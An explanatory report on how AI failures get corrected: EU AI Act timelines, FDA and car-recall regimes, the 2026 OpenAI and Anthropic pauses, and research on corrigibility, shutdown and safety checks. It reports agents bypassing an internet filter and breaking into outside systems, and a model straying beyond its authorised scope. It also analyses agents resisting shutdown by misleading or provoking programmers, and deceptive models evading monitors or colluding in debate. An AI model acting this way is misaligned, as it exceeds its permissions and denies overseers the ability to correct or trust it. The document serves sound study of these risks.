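The Omnibus also imposes a duty to repair that begins sooner, on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The safeguards must prevent such material and correct observed or reported misuse, including new ways around them. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, corrections must be reasonable given how the provider released the system,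 for example as open source. Lawmakers seem to have accepted that a provider can do less about copies it no longer controls.

### When the European duties begin

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
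| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The first two rows include logging, human oversight and the duty to correct. The third includes a duty to report serious incidents, which applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Article 113* of the Act gives the original starting dates, and *Article 93* on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms the date for the Commission's powers.

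The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now start later, so the deadlines can have little effect until then.

A hiring system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design changes significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding systems that work well. But it also gives the owner of a faulty system a reason to choose a small patch over a thorough repair, because a significant change would trigger every duty at once, including a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

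### Approving changes in advance or recalling them afterwards

American regulators handle changes to medical devices and to cars in nearly opposite ways. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorise a medical AI system before doctors use it, and again before the manufacturer changes it in a way that could significantly affect safety. Repeated authorisation slows updates to software that manufacturers could improve every few months. Since 2022, the law has therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

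Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should contain a description of the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a system that marks growths during colonoscopy and plans to retrain it on images from new cameras. The company commits in its plan to release a retrained version only if it finds at least 90 per cent of the growths in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. It can then release a version that finds 92 per cent and meets the false-alarm limit without another application, but it cannot release one that finds only 88 per cent. A version that also judges whether a growth is cancerous needs a new application because the plan did not include that change.

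Nobody can write such a plan for a fault they haven't foreseen. But under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a manufacturer usually needs no new clearance for a change that only returns a device to its approved specification or only strengthens its security. Repairing a device therefore involves less regulatory work than extending it.

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no regulator approves their software before it goes on the road. If a company finds a safety defect, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and must then fix the defect for free. This is legally a recall even when the company makes the fix remotely through a software update.

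In December 2025 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November, before it filed the recall. Some owners never take a recalled car to a garage, so repairing every car within weeks is an advantage of software updates. It also helped that Waymo operates the cars itself.

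Yet the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo updated the software. A recall can be complete once every car has the new software, even if the software does not fully correct the fault. The FDA's method would have required evidence that the change worked before it reached passengers, but the faulty version would have stayed on the road during the tests unless Waymo had taken the cars out of service.

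### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

No law required AI companies to slow deployment in the summer of 2026, but two chose to do so after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Company | What it paused | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training by reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
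| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved it |

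OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the September pause came after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

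The September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. A few weeks were evidently not enough to find every gap. The August pause may still have been useful, since it may have prevented worse incidents and the agent may have exploited a different weakness. In each case, the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

Company policy gives little assurance that such pauses will happen again. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, but outsiders can no longer hold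 it to a commitment to pause.

### "An extra year or two"

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a longer and more general slowdown. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to contribute to their own improvement, and he wanted to gain "an extra year or two". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

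Extra time is worth having if people use it to make later failures easier to correct. Developers could build tests for faults they currently find by accident, hospitals could patch their software, and governments could decide who may order a shutdown.

A company that pauses alone can delay progress at the frontier by no more than its lead over its closest rival. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and stops for a year while that rival continues at the same speed. The rival catches up after six months and then takes the lead. The world's most capable system arrives only six months later than it would have, and a less cautious company may own it. For gaining a year or two, Amodei's second and third steps therefore matter more than the first.

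Competitors that agree to slow down may also run into competition law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a product it knows to be unsafe, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern about progress across the whole industry.

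The US government has openly opposed a slowdown. President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. His government has also agreed with China to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. This could help each side learn of a failure sooner and might be a first step towards the international cooperation Amodei wants, but neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

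Others doubt that people would use the time well, and the AI Act provides some evidence for this. The Act entered into force in August 2024, which left standards bodies and governments two years to prepare for the first high-risk duties. According to the Omnibus, both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. Lawmakers responded by giving standards bodies and governments another 16 months.

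The European delay differs from a pause in development because it postponed the safeguards while companies kept releasing new systems. A pause would hold back the systems, so wasted time would do less harm. Still, a pause that ends on a fixed date puts little pressure on anyone to finish the work. OpenAI's condition in September, that it would resume once it had better safeguards, creates more pressure, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition. Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could check that decision if the companies let them see the evidence and publish what they find.

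## When correcting mistakes afterwards is not enough

A pause in AI development gains time, but the time is useful only if people can find and fix what is wrong. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that the greatest danger lies in the cases where they can't. His argument has five steps:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change the design until it works.
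2. If people can see an AI system's problems and keep working on them, they can probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse.
3. People therefore probably survive in any future where this loop works for AI.
4. The futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones in which the loop breaks.
5. Anyone who wants to prevent that outcome should mostly work on the futures where the loop breaks.

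This example uses invented numbers to show how step 4 follows. Suppose the loop works in 80 per cent of possible futures, and AI is fatal in 1 per cent of those. In the other 20 per cent the loop breaks, and AI is fatal in half of them. The total risk is 0.8 + 10 = 10.8 per cent, and 93 per cent of that risk comes from futures where the loop breaks.

Step 2 leaves out whether people are willing to act. Organisations leave known security holes open for weeks, and a company that sees a fault in its model may release it anyway to stay ahead of a rival. If this failure to act made AI fatal in 10 per cent of the futures where people could have corrected it, those futures would contribute 8 of the 18 percentage points of total risk, and step 4 would be much weaker.

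Step 5 also assumes that people can achieve something where trial and error fails. One reader of the essay pointed out that technical progress usually comes from trial and error, so work without it may achieve little. With the original numbers, halving the risk in futures where the loop works would lower the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points. A project aimed at futures where it fails would have to remove 4 per cent of the risk there to do as well. Even that small reduction may be hard to achieve if nobody can test whether the project is succeeding.

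### Between working and failing

Another reader objected that Wentworth sets up a false dichotomy, because correction can work partly. On this view, people survive if correction works well enough, and a method that improves it a little may get it to that point.

Suppose a model has 100 serious faults, and each round of testing and retraining removes half of those that remain. After five rounds, about 3 are left. If each round removed 60 per cent instead, about 1 would be left, so a modest improvement in each round would cut the number left by two thirds. But if no test detects 5 of the 100 faults, those 5 remain after any number of rounds.

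Wentworth replied that he thinks the loop is almost certain to fail for highly capable AI. If he is wrong, he expects ordinary business to provide enough correction, since customers complain and engineers fix what they complain about. Extra research on the same methods would then make the difference only by a strange coincidence. His critic answered that such research might still be the most useful kind even if it mattered in only 5 per cent of futures.

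The critic is right that the loop can work to different degrees. Wentworth bases his confidence that it will fail on analogies, which show how correction can fail but not how often. The analogies are still worth examining one at a time, because each kind of failure needs a different defence.

### Harm faster than any response

For a time on the early internet, attackers moved faster than anyone could defend against them. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that worms, programs that spread themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage. Fifteen-year-olds could launch attacks that took down leading shopping sites and search engines.

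Suppose a worm starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every ten seconds. After 17 doublings, in under three minutes, it has infected about 131,000 computers. Even a security team that had cut its response time from an hour to ten minutes would arrive after all the damage was done. Only defences already in place, such as security patches, would have helped.

The internet recovered from worms because people could clean and patch the infected computers. So a fast failure is fatal only if its first burst does permanent harm or disables the people who would repair it.

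Wentworth's extreme case is a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Developers would have tested their safeguards only on weaker systems, and the design of whichever system made the jump would have to be right on the first try.

### Faults that nobody sees

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people took decades to become clear. Wentworth points out that nobody could have found the problem by testing the petrol in a laboratory. A test would have had to run for decades on a huge number of people, which is in effect what happened when the petrol went on sale. A staged release would not have helped either, unless each stage had lasted for years.

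Trying to remove faults can also make them harder to see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently and the customers are no better off.

He thinks the same happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This removes the faults people notice but favours any they consistently overlook. It can happen even with weak models, because the model doesn't need to be cunning.

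GPT-4o's flattery supports both Wentworth and his critic. OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings and relied on similar ratings in its trial, so the trial missed the flattery, but users noticed it within days of the full release. The worst faults would be those that no available measure detects.

Sometimes people can see a danger and still not recognise it. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says the ritual lets people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from someone he may not be able to trust. A cautious lord might still learn a lot by having a pinch of the powder burned at a distance. People who oversee a highly capable AI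 will need similarly small, safe experiments, but they will not be able to test some claims this way.

### Effects that nobody can take back

Suppose somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works, and its owner posts the plans online. The generator can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody thought to ask about that. Wentworth uses this example to illustrate not knowing what to look for, but it also shows why people may notice a fault too late to correct it. Even if someone spots the danger an hour after the plans go online, other people may already have copies.

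Nobody can take back a model's weights, a person's address or the recipe for a poison once other people have it. Compensation may help someone whose address has leaked, but not the victims of a bomb.

People can sometimes block a later step instead. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials even if an AI has already given the information away. Wentworth's generator is so worrying because he assumes that anyone can build it at home from cheap parts, which leaves no later step to block. It is an open question whether any real technology is like that, so it makes sense to ask before publishing a design.

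### Why a system might work against its own correction

The loop can also break because the system interferes with it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this problem its best-known formulation. They list four minimum requirements for a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
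- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

A system that pursues a goal may fail these requirements without anything like fear or resentment. Suppose a very capable refund assistant has the goal of minimising open complaints. The shop realises it should have asked for satisfied customers and wants to change the goal. The assistant evaluates this change by its current goal. It would close fewer complaints with the new goal, so the change scores badly, and any action that prevents the change scores well. The argument applies to almost any goal, because a system can usually achieve its goal more fully if it keeps running and the goal stays the same.

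An ordinary refund assistant could do nothing about the change. Soares and colleagues stress that the problem arises only when a system is capable enough to consider disabling its off-switch, misleading its programmers or making copies of itself without one.

One might try to solve this by giving the agent a reward for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the size of this reward is hard to get right. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. It could spend 1 point on misleading them, which would cut the chance to 10 per cent, or 1 point on provoking them, which would raise it to 90 per cent. If it gets a score of *c* for shutting down when told to, its expected scores are:

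leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*

mislead the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*

provoke the programmers: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*

| Reward for shutting down (*c*) | Leave alone | Mislead | Provoke | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Mislead |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave alone |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 | Provoke |

If the reward is below 7.75, the agent does best by keeping people from pressing the button. If it is above 10.25, the agent does best by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. At a reward of 10, the agent is indifferent between running and shutting down, so it has no reason to put effort into either kind of manipulation. But it also has no reason to put effort into repairing a broken button, so it doesn't meet the third requirement. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their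 requirements.

They also reject simply adding penalties for deception, because an agent that still benefits from misleading people would search for ways to do so that the penalty does not cover. They compare such an agent to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

### Uncertainty, combined goals and newer proposals

An agent that is unsure of its goal may have a reason not to disable its off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, in which an agent treats a person's decision as evidence about what it should do. Suppose a planned action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If a person who always knows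 which case it is can stop the action, waiting for that person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

This reason to wait weakens if people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2, no better than acting at once. The reason also disappears if the agent becomes sure that its action is good. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may be uncertain about the wrong thing. If its programmers have told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist when the programmers try to stop it from drugging everyone.

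Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the case for expecting AI agents to resist shutdown needs more premises than its supporters have defended. Survival may help an agent achieve almost any single goal, but an agent can have many goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, may count against resisting. For example, Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Many goals would also be harder to achieve after a catastrophe, so supporters have to explain why an agent would resist shutdown when its own actions were about to cause one.

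Thorstad is right that the conclusion doesn't follow for every combination of goals. But an agent with a mistaken idea of human welfare might not count its own actions as a catastrophe, as in the example of the drugs. The argument shows that resistance is possible and why it might happen, but not how likely it is.

Tests don't provide one either. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tried to stop seven current models in the middle of a task. Most of them nearly always complied, but none did so in every scenario.

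Newer designs solve parts of the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates, but the original goal still determines whether the system keeps people informed enough to know when to stop it and whether stopping it is safe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof, but the developer still has to train the system to accurately recognise the things the proof refers to. Thorstad warns that designs meant to solve the shutdown problem can make a system perform much worse, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

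### Whether people can iterate towards corrigibility

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. *The Veto Variable* explains that he thinks training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may lead to a stable outcome, because a roughly corrigible agent would help people correct the ways in which it is not corrigible. Others worry that training will instead produce an agent that guards its goals and only pretends to defer. *The Veto Variable* finds no result that settles the dispute.

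Max Harms explores a version of the hopeful view in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth. He imagines a fairly powerful AI that usually accepts correction in situations like those in its training. People can read its reasoning, specialists study its internal workings, and an extremely careful team tries to trap it into misbehaving. Harms asks whether such a team could gradually make the AI fully corrigible.

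Harms thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether people can know this in advance. He sorts the dangers into three groups and guesses how likely each is to be fatal: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in capability, 50 per cent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility is. The chance of escaping all three is then 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

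He describes this as thinking aloud, and the figure assumes that the dangers are independent. With the same three guesses, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent if the dangers tend to occur together, or as low as zero if they tend to occur separately.

Wentworth's main answer is that training rewards an AI's outputs and cannot directly reward how it thinks. An AI that only writes convincing reports about searching itself for faults could score as well as one that does search. Harms compares this to teaching algebra. A student who gives the right answers may have learned a few tricks or be cheating, but passing each harder test without the teacher in the room is some evidence of real understanding.

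Wentworth replies that such indirect evidence usually misleads people, because they misunderstand how what they measure relates to what they care about. The claim seems too strong as a general rule, since teachers find out which students know algebra. It is more convincing when the student knows what the teacher is looking for and is better at the subject than the teacher.

Harms proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, so that it has no other aim to protect. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

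### Dependence that builds up step by step

Correction can also become impossible gradually, if people take many small steps that they could reverse individually but not all together. Collingridge made a similar point about technologies that become entrenched.

Suppose the refund shop hands one task after another to AI, and each new system exchanges data with all the earlier ones. Separating any two systems costs $1,000. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so the cost of undoing everything grows much faster than the number of systems.

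| Systems | Cost of removing the newest one | Cost of undoing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| 15 | $14,000 | $105,000 |
| 20 | $19,000 | $190,000 |

If the shop has $100,000 to spend, it can no longer afford to go back once it adds the fifteenth system. This is easy to miss, because the manager who approves that system can truthfully say that removing it alone would cost only $14,000. A shop that kept its systems separate would avoid most of this cost but lose some of the convenience of connecting them.

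The shop can at least calculate what going back would cost, but people's ability to notice mistakes may decline without anyone measuring it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that this decline is the most serious risk from AI. In their view, AI systems produce plausible errors and also weaken the habits and institutions that would have caught them. People check less because the system is usually right. Reviewers keep their titles but lose the time, knowledge or authority to disagree. AI-written text fills the sources that people would use to check an answer.

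Their paper is a perspective piece and reports no measurements of its own. Its claims have very different support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| People often accept wrong recommendations from AI, and explanations don't reliably prevent this | Measured in experiments with users |
| Models trained repeatedly on AI-written data lose variety if they get too little fresh human data | Measured in experiments with models |
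| Web searches may increasingly return AI-written text and draw on fewer kinds of source | Early research, which Kasneci and Kasneci treat as a warning sign |
| Human review often becomes a formality | Argued, with support from research on automation and organisations |
| Society is becoming worse at correcting errors | Argued |

The paper's graphs of growing over-reliance and declining oversight illustrate the idea and are not based on data. An experiment in which people accept bad advice for an hour doesn't show that a profession loses its judgement over ten years. The evidence from software is mixed, since engineers at one company reviewed a smaller share of changes without having to reverse more of them.

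Kasneci and Kasneci suggest ways to test the claim. An organisation could record how long it takes to detect and recover from errors, and what share of seriously wrong outputs people correct before anyone acts on them. It could also plant known mistakes and count how many its reviewers find. If a shop planted 20 wrong refunds a month and its clerks went from catching 18 to catching 11 over a year, it would have a warning before a real failure. Nobody has published such figures for society as a whole.

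### Bumpers for a misaligned model

Samuel Bowman of Anthropic accepts that developers may build a misaligned model, one with aims they did not intend, and may not understand why. He argues that they can still catch and correct it, using checks that he compares to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. The developer inspects the model's internal workings, tries to provoke bad behaviour, reads its written reasoning and watches it after release. If any check shows a problem, the developer returns to an earlier point in training and tries again.

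Bowman expects that half a dozen good checks would together catch any dangerous model of roughly human ability, even if no single check is reliable. To avoid being caught, the model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its reasoning or internal patterns, and tell real opportunities to do harm from many fake ones, while people regularly checked its work. This is a strong reply to Wentworth, because a deceptive model has to get past every check, and developers can improve the checks before they need them.

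Bowman also assumed that models would not do much more hidden reasoning than they did in 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since weakened that assumption, because it has a looped design and its written reasoning reveals less. Bumpers that do not depend on written reasoning are unaffected, but the developer has fewer good bumpers left.

He would test the bumpers by having researchers who know all of them try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If the researchers succeed, the developer learns where to improve. Failure is weaker evidence that the bumpers work, because the researchers will have tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

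Bowman acknowledges that his argument may not hold once AI systems are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they may then find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore depends on having judged those earlier systems correctly, because they would design the next set of checks.

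### When safeguards fail together

Bowman describes the bumpers as "largely-independent", and how many faults they catch together depends heavily on that independence. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third checks add nothing and 10 per cent get past.

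A small overlap is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose 2 per cent of faults defeat every check, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The checks miss the remaining faults independently, each at a rate of 8.2 per cent, so that each still misses 10 per cent overall. The share that gets past all three is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05 per cent

This is about twenty times the figure for independent checks. More checks with the same weakness could never bring it below 2 per cent, but one check that catches half of the shared faults would bring it to about 1 per cent. A developer with three good tests should therefore look for a different kind of test before building a fourth of the same kind.

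Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far safety methods share weaknesses. They judged which of seven methods might be defeated by each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early to deceive. Three methods that developers can easily add to today's training were vulnerable to the same five conditions: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one.

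Other methods' failure conditions overlapped less. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the AIs collude. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion does not affect this method, but a model that learned early to deceive might fool it. According to Dung and Mai's table, both methods clearly fail under only one condition, when a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Six of the seven methods fail under that condition.

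These are judgements, not test results. For one method, the table and the accompanying text disagree about whether deception and collusion are a problem. Dung and Mai also studied training methods and left out monitoring and safety tests, which make up most of Bowman's bumpers, so their work doesn't show that the bumpers share weaknesses. It does show that having several methods doesn't prove they are independent, and that developers need to check for overlap.

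Developers could test whether their checks share a weakness by running them on models with planted faults. If three checks each missed 10 of 100 faulty models and failed independently, usually no model would get past all three, so even two or three that did would suggest a shared weakness. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the results would be weak evidence about systems much more capable than those tested.

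### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan also want to spread defences across society. They define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, and contrast it with non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint. It was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are widely known. If governments relied on restrictions alone, a breakthrough that made models cheap to train could defeat those restrictions at once and leave society unprepared.

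Resilience also helps when nobody has predicted where the harm will come from. A hospital that can restore its records is better off after an attack by a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning agent. Because the defences belong to many organisations, one mistaken decision does not remove them all.

The approach works better for some of the four ways that correction can fail than for others. Patches and screening help against fast attacks if they are in place beforehand, and control of materials can limit the damage from information that nobody can take back. Resilience helps less with a slow harm like leaded petrol, because people don't adapt to something they haven't noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing here about people who misuse AI, and they don't address a system that works against its own correction. A society that could recover from many attacks by criminals might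 not recover from a highly capable system that kept looking for new weaknesses.

They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a government can restrict an AI company with a single order. They suspect that this makes restrictions tempting even where resilience would protect people better.

Defences in different organisations can also fail together. Thousands of organisations had separately chosen CrowdStrike's software to protect their computers, and one faulty file crashed computers at all of them on the same morning. If hospitals, schools and power companies all buy their protection from the same AI supplier, one fault at that supplier may disable all their defences at once. A hospital would be safer if it also had protection that didn't depend on that supplier, such as backups held by another company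 and staff who can work from paper records.
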